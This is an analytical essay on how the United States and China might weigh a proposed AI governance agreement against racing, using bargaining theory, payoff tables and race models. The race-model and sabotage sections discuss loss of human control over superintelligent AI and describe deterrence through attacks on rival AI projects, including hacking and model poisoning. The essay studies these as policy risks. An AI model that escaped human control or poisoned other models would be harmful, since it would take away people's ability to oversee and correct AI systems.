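# International bargaining over AI governance: how major powers weigh a proposed agreement against having none

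## What is being bargained over, and how a state compares its options

International bargaining over AI governance is negotiation between governments about how they will develop, limit or share the most advanced artificial intelligence. Most proposals centre on the United States and China, whose companies and laboratories build the leading systems. No court or police force can hold either state to a promise, so each judges an agreement by its own interests, and continues to do so after signing. The tools for analysing that judgement come from bargaining theory and from political science, which has long applied the theory to war and diplomacy. Bargaining theory is the part of game theory that deals with parties who could all gain from a deal but want different terms.

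A government considering a draft agreement can accept the terms, hold out for better ones, or go without. The arrangements under discussion are of three kinds. Incident channels let governments report AI accidents and attacks to one another, and were a subject of the 2026 dialogue between the United States and China. Verified limits or pauses stop AI development short of some level of capability and let each side check that the other has stopped. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, which makes the United States and China the first members of its governing council. Divisions of future power or resources fix in advance what share each state will hold after AI has transformed the economy. The research organisation Forethought analyses such deals in *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under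 Uncertainty?* (2026).

A state's alternative to an agreement depends on which of these agreements is proposed. A state that refuses a pause can still set up an incident channel, so its best fallback may well be a different agreement. Sebenius (2017) argues more generally in *BATNAs in Negotiation* that a fallback has meaning only relative to a particular counterpart and class of deals.

### The no-agreement value and the bargaining range

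To choose among its options, the government needs to compare the draft with its *no-agreement value*, which is what it expects to get if the parties reach no agreement. Economists also call this a reservation value, and game theorists call it a disagreement point. It is the value to the government of its BATNA, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is a course of action such as racing ahead alone. The term BATNA comes from the handbook *Getting to Yes* by Roger Fisher, William Ury and Bruce Patton.

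The *bargaining range* is the set of terms that are worth more to each party than its no-agreement value. The *surplus* is an agreement's total value to the parties minus the sum of their no-agreement values.

Suppose an agreement is worth 100 in total to two states. Without one, the leader, which is ahead in frontier AI (the most capable systems of the day), expects 40, and the follower expects 20. These figures are invented for illustration; nobody has measured the real ones. The two states expect 60 between them without an agreement, so the surplus from agreeing is 40. The leader gains if its share is above 40. The follower gains if it gets more than 20, which leaves the leader less than 80. The leader's share can therefore lie anywhere from 40 to 80, and at either end one state is indifferent between signing and refusing.

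| Leader's share | Follower's share | Leader's gain over 40 | Follower's gain over 20 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 70 | −10 | +50 | Leader refuses |
| 50 | 50 | +10 | +30 | Both gain |
| 75 | 25 | +35 | +5 | Both gain |
| 90 | 10 | +50 | −10 | Follower refuses |

Within the range, every point one state gains is a point the other loses, so two governments can both want an agreement and still disagree about which one. The range also depends on what each state would get without an agreement. If the leader's no-agreement value rose to 55, its share would have to be between 55 and 80, and the surplus would fall to 25. If that value rose to 80, there would be no surplus to divide.

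Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives the standard account of where numbers like the 40 and the 20 come from, for the case where the alternative to agreement is a war. Two states, A and B, dispute an issue whose possible settlements run from 0 to 1, and A wants 1. If they fight, A wins with probability p, the winner takes everything, and the two sides bear costs c_A and c_B. War is then worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. If both states are risk-neutral, any settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B is better for both than fighting. The width of that range is c_A + c_B, so the states can gain from agreeing because fighting destroys something. In Fearon's example, two players can split $100 by agreement, or pay $20 each to fight for all of it at even odds. Fighting is worth $30 to each, so both do better with any split that gives each at least $31.

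The example with the leader and the follower fits this pattern. Suppose the leader has a 60 per cent chance of winning a race for the whole 100, and each state loses 20 by racing, whether or not it wins. The leader then expects 60 − 20 = 40 and the follower 40 − 20 = 20, and the surplus of 40 is the total that the two states lose by racing. Other assumptions give the same values, such as even odds with racing losses of 10 for the leader and 30 for the follower. We therefore can't tell from a state's no-agreement value alone whether it is confident of winning or expects to lose little by racing.

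The costs of having no agreement don't have to come from war. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes the alternative to agreement as an uncoordinated race with a significant risk of severe harm to both sides, for example through catastrophic misuse of AI, a great-power war or the loss of human control over AI systems. Such a risk makes having no agreement worse for both sides, which widens the range of agreements they would both accept.

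### Holding out for better terms

An offer worth more than no agreement may still be worth less than waiting. Sebenius distinguishes three ways of saying no. In a "tactical no", a party rejects an offer in the hope of a better one. In a "no to re-set", it refuses and acts away from the table to improve its own fallback or damage the other side's. In a "final no", it goes without an agreement. In each case, the least a party should accept is the expected value of what would follow its refusal, which may include more bargaining.

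Suppose the leader has an offer worth 50. It believes that refusing will bring an offer of 65 with probability q, and that otherwise the talks will collapse and leave it with 40. Holding out is then worth 65q + 40(1 − q), which is more than 50 whenever q is above 0.4. If the leader puts q at 0.6, holding out is worth 55, so it will reject the 50 even though that is better than the 40 it would get with no agreement. This is rational, but it means that a refusal is poor evidence of where the bargaining range lies.

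Time also affects how the options compare. Sebenius describes a commercial negotiation in which delay strengthens one firm's finances while quickly bankrupting the other. The stronger firm's best alternative to signing is to keep negotiating without agreeing. A leading state that expects its lead to grow has a similar reason to wait, as does a follower that expects to catch up. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) notes that a state's incentives on entering an agreement may depend sensitively on the gap in capabilities between the leading state and the next one. A government that builds data centres or cuts off its rival's chip supply during negotiations is trying to change that gap before agreeing to terms, which Sebenius calls a re-set.

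### What follows a refusal

A state considering a draft agreement has to compare it with what would happen without one, rather than with today's situation, because AI systems keep improving and governments keep investing in them whether or not anybody signs. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, divides the competition over artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of the work people do) into four phases: both states pursue it, one is close to having it, one has it and the other does not, and both have it (CNAS 2026). A government that turns down an agreement in the first phase is choosing some path through the later ones.

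The theory distinguishes the status quo from what each side would get if bargaining failed. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein sets out a version of Fearon's model that includes the status quo as a separate quantity. (His subject is war between AI systems and people, but the structure carries over.) If the odds are even and fighting destroys a fifth of the resources, war is worth 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 to each side, and both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.4 and 0.6 to war. This range is the same whether A holds 0.3 or 0.5 today. The present share only determines whether a side would rather fight than keep the status quo, as A would at 0.3 but not at 0.5. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), also about people and AI systems, draws the same lesson from the mathematician John Nash's theory, in which the disagreement point need not equal what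 a party had before bargaining began.

A state can therefore do well to sign an agreement that leaves it worse off than it is now. Gruber argues in *Ruling the World* (2000) that this happened in European monetary union and in NAFTA, the North American trade agreement. Some members lost relative to the original situation but stayed in because the others had what he calls "go-it-alone power". Many of those who benefited would have continued to benefit without them. Suppose, in the running example, that the follower's position today is worth 35 and the terms would give it 30. Signing would leave it 5 worse off than today, but 10 better off than the 20 it can expect after refusing. If it insists on 35, the leader can get at most 65. If the leader's position today is worth 70 and it insists on keeping that, no terms will satisfy both, although the surplus of 40 is still available. Comparing the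 terms with today's position can also lead a state to accept too little. A leader that holds 30 today should not take 35 merely because it is an improvement, if it expects 40 from the race.

Forethought's analysis of resource-sharing follows this rule. In its illustration, each power holds 10 units, but the relevant comparison is between a guaranteed 5,000 and a gamble that ends with either 10,000 or 1. *Freeing Thucydides*, a speculative essay on settlements that AI systems might enforce, similarly argues that such a settlement has to be better than the alternative, even if leaders don't trust it absolutely. The essay assumes the alternative is a preemptive war or falling decisively behind within months.

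A state can find burdensome terms acceptable if it expects having no agreement to be much worse. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* says that states accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, which they might otherwise have resented as expensive or as an intrusion on sovereignty, because they strongly believed that the risk of nuclear war would be unacceptable without agreements. The paper assumes that states willing to negotiate limits on AI would probably have a similar conviction about AI. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, offers some support for this, reporting that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. But governments that agree a danger exists can still differ widely on how probable it is, and that probability affects how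 each government values having no agreement.

### The best alternative and the likely one

The word "best" in BATNA can also mislead a negotiator into comparing an offer with the best possible outcome. *BATNA MLATNA No Big Difference Right* describes a plaintiff who could win $1 million at trial if everything went her way, but whose case is worth $100,000 once she allows for the risks. She would be foolish to reject $500,000 because it is less than a million. The article recommends considering the "most likely alternative" instead. The same writer later conceded, in ADR Times' *Confusing Dispute Resolution Jargon*, that he had been wrong to accuse almost everyone in the field of misusing the older term.

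"Best" and "likely" are both imprecise here. "Best" should describe the action, not its luckiest result. "Likely" should refer to the average of the possible results, weighted by probability, not the single most probable one. If the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of winning $1 million and otherwise gets nothing, her case is worth $100,000 on average, although the most probable verdict is zero. Planning around the worst case doesn't solve the problem either, and *Take your BATNA to the Next Level*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, advises against it.

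Judging the outcome without a deal is harder for a state than for the plaintiff, because a rival state is trying to beat it and the judge is not trying to beat her. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the research institute RAND, models the race between the United States and China as a game. He begins with a single-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Mutual cooperation gives the most economic growth in his model, yet the equilibrium is mutual sabotage. The payoffs are assumptions, and a game with one round leaves no room for later retaliation or repair. Still, the result shows why a government is mistaken to choose its best move as if its rival will not respond. Suppose the leader thinks it would get 70 by racing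 unopposed and the follower, making the same mistake, thinks it would get 45. Together they demand 115 out of 100, so no deal seems possible. Once each allows for the other's response, the figures are 40 and 20 again.

Sebenius criticises textbook accounts of BATNA for much the same reason. They describe it as what a party can achieve without the other side, which suits a buyer who can go to another shop but not a dockworkers' union negotiating with the shipping companies of its own coast. The union and the companies will still be dealing with each other after the talks fail, as will the United States and China.

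### What the model takes for granted

The comparison so far treats each state as one actor with one set of aims, a simplification that later sections relax. Fearon says in a note that "rational unitary-actor explanations" would have been a more accurate label for his subject. He leaves aside wars that benefit leaders while harming the population, though he considers such mechanisms very important in practice. With AI, the ministries, the companies and the ruling party may each have a different no-agreement value, and the negotiators may not be the people who bear the burdens of the outcome.

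The model also requires that a state can compare the draft and the fallback on one scale. This takes work even in business. The Program on Negotiation describes a manager who nearly switched insurers for a rate 30 per cent below his renewal quote. After adjusting for differences buried in the two policies, he found that the renewal was the better deal. For an AI treaty, a government must weigh inspections and slower progress against the odds of winning a race and the odds of a disaster. To find the bargaining range, each state needs to make that comparison only for itself. Calculating the surplus also requires a common unit for the two states' values, because it adds the leader's 40 to the follower's 20.

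Finally, the terms have to be divisible. If the only feasible agreements were the first and last rows of the table, which give the leader 30 or 90, one side or the other would refuse each of them and the surplus would be lost. Fearon accepts that indivisibility could in principle explain a war but doubts that it often does, because states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. The United States, for example, bought Louisiana and Alaska. He grants that these solutions are often politically impossible. The dispute that set off the Franco-Prussian war was over which prince should have the Spanish throne, and presumably no one considered having the candidates alternate. Powell (2006) goes further and disputes that indivisible issues eliminate the bargaining range at all.

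A lottery shows why he might be right. If the two states drew lots at even odds between the 90 and the 30, the leader would expect 60 and the follower 40, and both would prefer the draw to having no agreement. They would still prefer it at any chance of the 90 between one in six and five in six. But after the draw, the loser would have to honour a result worth less to it than having no agreement.

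## What each power expects if there is no agreement

In the running example, the leader's 40 and the follower's 20 each stand for a forecast of how a race between the United States and China would go. Each forecast combines five judgements: how likely the state is to win, what winning would be worth to it, what losing would be worth to it, how likely the race is to end in a catastrophe that ruins both sides, and how likely the rival is to respond with sabotage or war. Analysts disagree about whether an AI agreement is possible mostly because they assume different values for these five.

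### How much risk makes an agreement better

Leave sabotage and war aside for now. Suppose a state wins the race with probability q. Winning is worth W to it and losing is worth L. A catastrophe, which is worth 0 to both sides, happens with probability r. The race is then worth

(1 − r)(qW + (1 − q)L).

If an agreement that carries no risk is worth A, the state prefers the agreement whenever

r > 1 − A / (qW + (1 − q)L).

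The right-hand side is the state's *signing threshold*, the risk of catastrophe above which it would rather sign than race. Suppose W = 100, L = 10 and A = 50, figures invented for illustration. A state with even odds of winning expects 55 from a race that ends safely, so it prefers the agreement once the risk passes about 9 per cent. A leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning expects 82, so it prefers the agreement only once the risk passes about 39 per cent. A follower with a 20 per cent chance expects only 28, so it prefers the agreement even if there is no risk at all.

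Two governments can therefore agree on the size of the risk and still disagree about signing. If both put it at 20 per cent, the follower wants the agreement and the leader would rather race. Raising the agreement's value to the leader from 50 to 66 would be just enough to make the leader prefer it.

The formula makes the agreement look better than it is by assuming that signing removes all risk of catastrophe. If there were a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe even with an agreement, say because of a secret project, the signing threshold at even odds would rise from 9 to about 14 per cent. The formula also ignores any aversion to risk over resources, because it values a gamble at its average outcome.

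### What winning and losing are worth

The usual argument for racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive tasks, assumes that winning is worth an enormous amount and losing is worth almost nothing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that states with superintelligence would completely dominate those without it. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept this premise for the sake of argument and examine what it requires. First, military capability would have to improve extremely fast, because rivals could keep up with gradual progress or intervene in time. Superintelligence would also have to undermine nuclear deterrence, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons can't be completely dominated.

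In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon argues that AGI will provide neither a reliable disarming strike against a well-prepared nuclear power nor a perfect defence against its missiles. No one could test such a strike under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys, randomise its movements, disconnect its systems from networks or find other ways to deliver its weapons. Even a state with a huge economic and conventional military advantage could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) also questions whether the winner of such a race could completely dominate the loser.

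If they are right, winning is worth less and losing is less damaging. Suppose winning is worth 70 and losing 40. A state with even odds of winning still expects 55 from a safe race, so its signing threshold stays at 9 per cent. The leader's threshold falls from 39 to 22 per cent, because more of its expected payoff came from the large prize.

Katzke and Futerman give another reason to place less value on winning. Whoever controlled a superintelligence strong enough to defeat foreign militaries would have the same advantage over everyone else at home, which would make a coup much more likely to succeed. Americans who favor racing often argue that the United States must protect liberal democracy from a Chinese victory. A government that believes this should value winning less to account for the chance that its own victory would end democracy. How much less depends on who would control the system,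 which the race model leaves out by treating each state as one actor.

### How likely a catastrophe is

Katzke and Futerman argue that losing control of a superintelligence must be more likely if the premise behind the race is true, namely that the system would give its owner a decisive advantage. They don't estimate the probability. A system that powerful must have improved very quickly, leaving little time to develop ways of controlling it. A race leaves even less room for this work because it moves effort from control research to capabilities. A system able to overwhelm the militaries of great powers would also be correspondingly dangerous if no one controlled it.

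Brundage, in the same volume as Fearon, argues that competition already leads companies to cut corners on safety and security, and that the consequences will grow as AI systems become more capable. Kreps, however, thinks the greater danger is a long period in which states are unsure how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate, and that a faster, more transparent race could be more stable. Her concern is mainly conflict between states. Even if she is right about that, a fast race could still raise the chance of losing control of the AI.

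Few actual estimates of the risk exist beyond what individuals have said. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, collects some of them. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 per cent or more. Sam Altman of OpenAI calls it "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind calls it "probably non-negligible". In the invented example, a risk of 10 per cent is barely enough for a state with even odds to prefer an agreement, and far too low for the leader with an 80 per cent chance. These estimates come from company heads, and the governments that would sign a treaty may think the risk is lower.

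### Would a state keep an agreement it prefers?

A state that would rather have an agreement than a race may do better still if it races while the other side holds back. Assume that a state racing alone is sure to come first and runs the same risk of catastrophe as two states racing. Breaking the agreement is then worth (1 − r)W, and keeping it is worth A. The state has no reason to cheat on a complying rival if

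r > 1 − A / W.

This *compliance threshold* is 50 per cent with the original figures. Together with the signing threshold, it separates three kinds of game. The table shows what a state with even odds would get in each.

| Risk of catastrophe | Both hold back | State races alone | Both race | Rival races alone | Kind of game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50 | 95 | 52.25 | 9.5 | State prefers the race |
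| 20% | 50 | 80 | 44 | 8 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 60% | 50 | 40 | 22 | 4 | Trust dilemma |

At a risk of 5 per cent, the state would rather both sides raced than both held back, so it would gain nothing from an equal agreement. At 20 per cent it is in a Prisoner's Dilemma, so an agreement needs a penalty for cheating. At 60 per cent its best move is to do whatever its rival does. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma or a *stag hunt*, after two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a rabbit alone. The hunters have no reason to cheat, but each needs to be confident that the other will turn up.

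One state may be ahead of the other. If the risk is 20 per cent and the leader has an 80 per cent chance of winning, the payoffs are as follows, with the leader's first.

| | Follower holds back | Follower races |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds back | 50, 50 | 8, 80 |
| Leader races | 80, 8 | 65.6, 22.4 |

The leader prefers racing to an equal agreement, while the follower would be much better off with the agreement. The race is worth 88 to the two together and an agreement is worth 100, so dividing the agreement's value unequally could still leave both better off than racing.

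### Models of the race

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, model two identical countries that each choose a baseline or an accelerated pace of development. Exactly one of them will develop AGI first. It gets a large payoff and the other gets a smaller one, which can be written W and L as above. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country is first with a probability x that is below one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them c, which represents misuse, loss of control or war. The game is a Prisoner's Dilemma when

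(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c

and a trust dilemma, which the report calls a coordination game, when c is larger. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating alone, before the cost. Abraham and colleagues keep these quantities abstract, so take W = 100, L = 10 and x = 0.2, which makes the gain 27. If c is 20, accelerating alone is worth 62 and mutual caution 55, so each country accelerates and both end up with 35. If c is 40, accelerating alone is worth only 42, and mutual caution is stable if each country expects it of the other.

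They also consider a version in which the countries choose a pace every round until AGI arrives. Each round that passes without AGI pays an interim return, for instance from ordinary AI products. Let p be the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. If the countries commit to a pace from the start, mutual caution is stable when the interim return from both being cautious exceeds the return from accelerating alone by more than

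((1 − p)/p) × ((0.5 − x)(W − L) − c).

With c at 20, caution must be worth at least 0.8 more per round if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving, and at least 7 more if that chance is 50 per cent. Cooperation is therefore harder to sustain when AGI seems close. Countries that can react to one another can also stay cautious until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. This threat can sustain cooperation if AGI is unlikely in any one round and mutual caution is worth more in the meantime than mutual acceleration, but only if each country can tell what the other is doing.

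The report lists many simplifications, including that both countries have the same information and the same view of the risks, that neither is ahead, and that the second country gains no advantage from copying the first. Cooperation in the model means going slower, and one of the countries will still build AGI, so the results apply more directly to safety standards or a slower pace than to a halt. The report still improves on Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), an early model of how capability, enmity and uncertain information affect the precautions that competing teams take. Abraham and colleagues note that the earlier model does not account for the incentives behind the players' investment decisions.

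The basic version of Root's model, the other one from RAND, ends in mutual sabotage. Root then adds repeated play, possible preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that follow from AGI breakthroughs, and finds that each strengthens the incentive to compete. Repeated play can help, however, in the model by Abraham and colleagues. Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when he includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Both RAND models assume their payoffs, so they can show what conditions cooperation would require but not whether those conditions hold.

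*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* models a complete halt. If both sides pause, nothing happens and each gets zero. If one side builds superintelligence, it either wins or loses control, and a loss of control is a disaster for everyone. The crossover from a Prisoner's Dilemma to a stag hunt depends only on how bad the disaster is compared with how good winning is. If they are equal in size, the risk of disaster has to exceed 50 per cent before a pause is stable. If the disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, 10 per cent is enough, and at 99 times, 1 per cent. (The compliance threshold above is the same calculation. It came out at 50 per cent because winning would add 50 to what a state has under the agreement, and catastrophe would take away 50.)

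The essay replies to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that deterrence can't work for AGI unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". A country can build nuclear weapons and keep them in reserve, but Ash thinks building AGI is the same act as using it, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. The essay shows that his figure follows only if winning is about as good as doom is bad. It calls treating doom as nine times as bad as winning is good a conservative assumption, since doom probably means extinction. One reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to save him from dying of old age might value winning far more than this ratio allows.

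The crossover does not depend on how bad losing is, because no one loses while both sides pause. It does matter in the model by Abraham and colleagues, where the countries keep developing AGI and a cautious one may come second. In this respect, a full halt is easier to keep than a slowdown, provided that each side believes the other has halted. But the severity of losing affects how confident each side must be. In the 60 per cent row of the first table, a state should hold back only if it is at least 64 per cent confident that its rival will too. If losing were as bad as catastrophe, it would need to be 67 per cent confident. If the risk were 80 per cent and losing were still worth 10, it would need to be only 23 per cent confident.

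Katzke and Futerman also conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, and that verification could support an agreement even if it were far from perfect. In their example, mutual cooperation is worth 10 to each state and mutual defection 1, while a lone defector gets 2 and a lone cooperator 0. (Their table fits this only if the column player's payoff comes first.) With these payoffs, a state can expect to do better by cooperating if it is just over 11 per cent confident that its rival will too. However, the numbers are invented, and the threshold is low because they make mutual cooperation five times as valuable as successful cheating. If the two were nearly equal in value, a state would have to be almost certain that its rival would cooperate.

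Another of their examples shows why a power's beliefs about what its rival will do matter so much. Suppose the United States thinks it could build superintelligence with a 10 per cent risk of losing control, that China is 20 per cent likely to build it if the United States holds back, and that a Chinese victory would be as bad as a loss of control. The United States then builds, because a 10 per cent chance of the worst outcome is better than a 20 per cent chance. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building to 5 per cent would reverse the decision, even if the United States felt the same about extinction and about China.

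### The case that states will race anyway

Aschenbrenner called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that falling a few months behind could leave them behind permanently. He also argued that in a close race, any arms control arrangement would be extremely unstable in the early phase around superintelligence, because breaking out of it would be too easy and too tempting.

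His argument gives a reason to doubt that warnings alone will make an agreement possible. If governments learn of the danger and the prize together, W rises along with r. In the invented example, raising the value of winning from 100 to 1,000 would raise the compliance threshold from 50 to 95 per cent. Katzke and Futerman reply that the premise that makes the prize so large also makes loss of control more likely and more severe. Both effects are plausible, and no one knows which is larger. Breakout is a separate difficulty. Even a state that does not want to cheat will race if it thinks it would discover its rival's cheating too late to respond.

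A stronger claim is that states will race even when they expect to be worse off for it. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls the conditions for this the "suicide region". The paper observes that the United States and China are speeding up, although standard theory predicts that investors will wait when a technology is volatile and uncertain. It argues that this is because leading is better than following, even when the expected value of leading is negative. It concludes that voluntary pauses are unlikely to work, because they don't change the payoffs. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, also argues that states will race even if a catastrophe is likely, because they consider guaranteed defeat worse. In its account, both sides share the risk of extinction but only the winner gets supremacy.

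Something similar can happen among companies. In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to achieve AGI when the market exceeds a critical size, even though achieving it has a negative expected value for them.

The suicide region shows how a race can continue when both sides would be better off without it. But the paper's conclusion about pauses needs a further assumption, because guaranteed defeat is the result of stopping alone, and under an agreement both states would stop. In the 60 per cent row of the table, a state whose rival is racing gets 22 by racing and 4 by holding back, so it races. If both held back, it would get 50 and have no reason to cheat. A voluntary pause might well fail there for lack of trust, but verification could then rescue it without changing the payoffs. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, verification would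 not be enough, and the paper would be right to call for restructuring the payoffs. Katja Grace makes a more basic objection to the language of racing in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). She argues that people going fast doesn't show that going fast is in their interest.

### Sabotage and war

The analysis so far assumes that the losing side accepts its loss. But a follower that expects the leader to gain permanent dominance has a strong reason to interfere first. With the original figures, a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe and an 80 per cent chance that the leader wins, the race is worth 73.8 to the leader and 25.2 to the follower. If sabotage could make the odds even, the race would be worth 49.5 to each. For that gain, the follower should be willing to run up to about a 49 per cent risk of a war worth nothing to it. The leader would then slightly prefer an agreement worth 50 to the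 race. The same logic applies to preventive war over shifting power, which has its own literature.

Katzke and Futerman argue that an American superintelligence project could avoid a serious risk of military conflict with China only if one of three conditions held. The first is that China doesn't understand what superintelligence means, in which case the United States would have no reason to race. The second is that the project stays secret, which is unlikely given its energy use, buildings and supply chains. The third is that China believes it could win, which implies a race so close that neither side has time to spare for safety. They also argue that good security wouldn't remove the risk, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep up by stealing the research. They cite a war game in which players who were behind regularly turned to direct military conflict. But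 players in a game don't suffer the consequences of a war, and real states have let rivals catch up before. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from getting the atomic bomb.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Under what they call *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction* (MAIM), by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction, any state that makes an aggressive bid for sole dominance in AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes attacks that could begin with hacking and model poisoning and escalate to the destruction of data centres or chip supply chains. States might carry out these attacks, or the threat alone might deter them from provocative projects. The paper considers such a regime a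 possible default that could arise without negotiation.

For a negotiating government, MAIM is therefore a forecast of what happens if the talks fail. If the forecast is right, the leader can't count on W, because its rivals would stop it before it won. Without an agreement, the powers would then be left with an uneasy mutual limit, and an agreement would be worth having mainly because it lowers the chance of a mistaken or escalating attack. If the forecast is wrong, failed talks lead to a race in which some attacks may happen anyway.

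*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says that in a stable regime each side must be able to see enough of the other's work and to sabotage it, and that states could improve both abilities. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a RAND researcher, argues that the threat of sabotage is not credible because neither country could carry it out without using nuclear weapons. This objection is serious because it is hard to believe that a state would start a nuclear war to stop a training run. Smaller attacks are more believable but less effective. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, delayed the Iranian programme but did not end it.

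Deterrence also requires a state to know who attacked it. Mueller, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, points out that cyberattacks, sabotage and assassinations might remain covert, which weakens any threat to punish them. He adds that stability depends on what leaders believe. If a government thinks its rival is about to gain the ability to launch a disarming first strike, it may attack even if Fearon is right that no such strike is possible.

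A state can also make itself less vulnerable to all of these outcomes without anyone's consent. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI ecosystem more resilient and prepare to counter AI-enabled military threats, whether or not it wins the race. In the terms used here, this raises the value of losing. If losing were worth 40 instead of 10, a state with even odds would be less willing to sign an agreement, doing so only when the risk passed 29 per cent, up from 9. But in the trust dilemma at 60 per cent risk, it would need less confidence in its rival, 55 per cent instead of 64.

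## When an agreement is better for both sides

The calculations so far valued a race at its average outcome. By that measure, an agreement can make both states better off only by preventing losses, such as damage from sabotage or the chance of a catastrophe. But a government may also dislike risking everything it has, and it can then gain by exchanging an uncertain outcome for a guaranteed one. Fearon notes that if both sides dislike risk, some settlements are better for both than war, even when fighting itself harms neither side.

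An agreement can benefit both sides by reducing risk, which is also why people buy insurance. In an example from Forethought, one of two parties will get 100 units of resources and the other 25, with even odds of either outcome. Each values resources by their square root, so 100 units are worth 10 to it and 25 units are worth 5. The gamble is worth 7.5 on average. A guaranteed 56.25 units would also be worth 7.5, so 56.25 is the gamble's *certainty equivalent*, the guaranteed amount that a party values as highly as the gamble. If the two parties agree to share equally, each is sure of 62.5. Each is better off by the equivalent of 6.25 units, even though the agreement produces nothing and prevents no damage.

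### Dividing future resources in advance

Forethought applies this reasoning to the United States and China. In its model, exactly one of them will gain a decisive strategic advantage (a lead large enough to dominate everyone else) unless they agree to share. The United States wins with probability p, and both governments agree on p. The winner controls 10,000 units of resources and the loser keeps 1. Both states value resources by their base-10 logarithm, so going from 10 units to 100 is worth as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000.

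On this scale, winning is worth 4 and losing is worth 0. The race is then worth 4p to the United States and 4(1 − p) to China. To turn these values back into guaranteed amounts of resources, we raise 10 to the power of each, which gives certainty equivalents of

10^(4p) for the United States and 10^(4(1 − p)) for China.

These are the two states' no-agreement values in units of resources. The surplus is whatever remains of the 10,000 units after each state has received its certainty equivalent:

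S(p) = 10,000 − 10^(4p) − 10^(4(1 − p)).

At even odds, each state's certainty equivalent is 10², or 100 units. An equal division would guarantee each state 5,000, fifty times as much. The surplus shrinks as one side becomes the clear favourite.

| US chance of winning | US certainty equivalent | China's certainty equivalent | Surplus | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | 98.0% |
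| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | 60.2% |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,689 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | 8.8% |

In this model, if the United States and China are equally likely to end up dominating the world, both would accept any division that gives each of them more than 1 per cent of the total. If the US chance is 99 per cent, the United States would want at least 91 per cent of the total, while China would accept about a hundredth of one per cent. Both would accept an equal split as long as the US chance is between about 8 and 92 per cent.

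The result depends heavily on the assumption that losing means near-total ruin. If the loser instead kept 1,000 units and the winner got 9,000, each state's certainty equivalent at even odds would be 3,000, and the surplus would fall from 98 to 40 per cent. Fearon's argument that AGI would not let anyone dominate a nuclear power therefore weakens the case for this kind of deal as well as the case for racing.

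Forethought's model also leaves out the risk of catastrophe. Any chance of ending with nothing would be infinitely bad on a logarithmic scale, so suppose that a catastrophe leaves each state with 1 unit. If the United States is 99 per cent likely to win a race that ends safely, adding a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe to the race raises the surplus from 8.8 to 63 per cent. Even a near-certain winner then has good reason to settle, provided that the agreement removes the risk.

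Dividing the resources would not remove the risk by itself. Two states that have promised to share the proceeds have less reason to hurry, but they could still build a system that neither can control, so much of the danger may remain. In forum comments on the model, posted under *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (Forethought and finm, 2026), Michael Dickens argued that governments willing to cooperate on superintelligence should agree not to build it until there is broad consensus on how to do so safely. Another commenter, OscarD, worried that two powers expanding into space side by side might still threaten or fight each other, and preferred a single jointly designed AI that gives weight to both countries' values. A pause reduces the danger but leaves open who will eventually win. To reduce the danger and also settle each side's share, the two states would probably need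 to combine a pause with a division of resources.

### Do governments value power this way?

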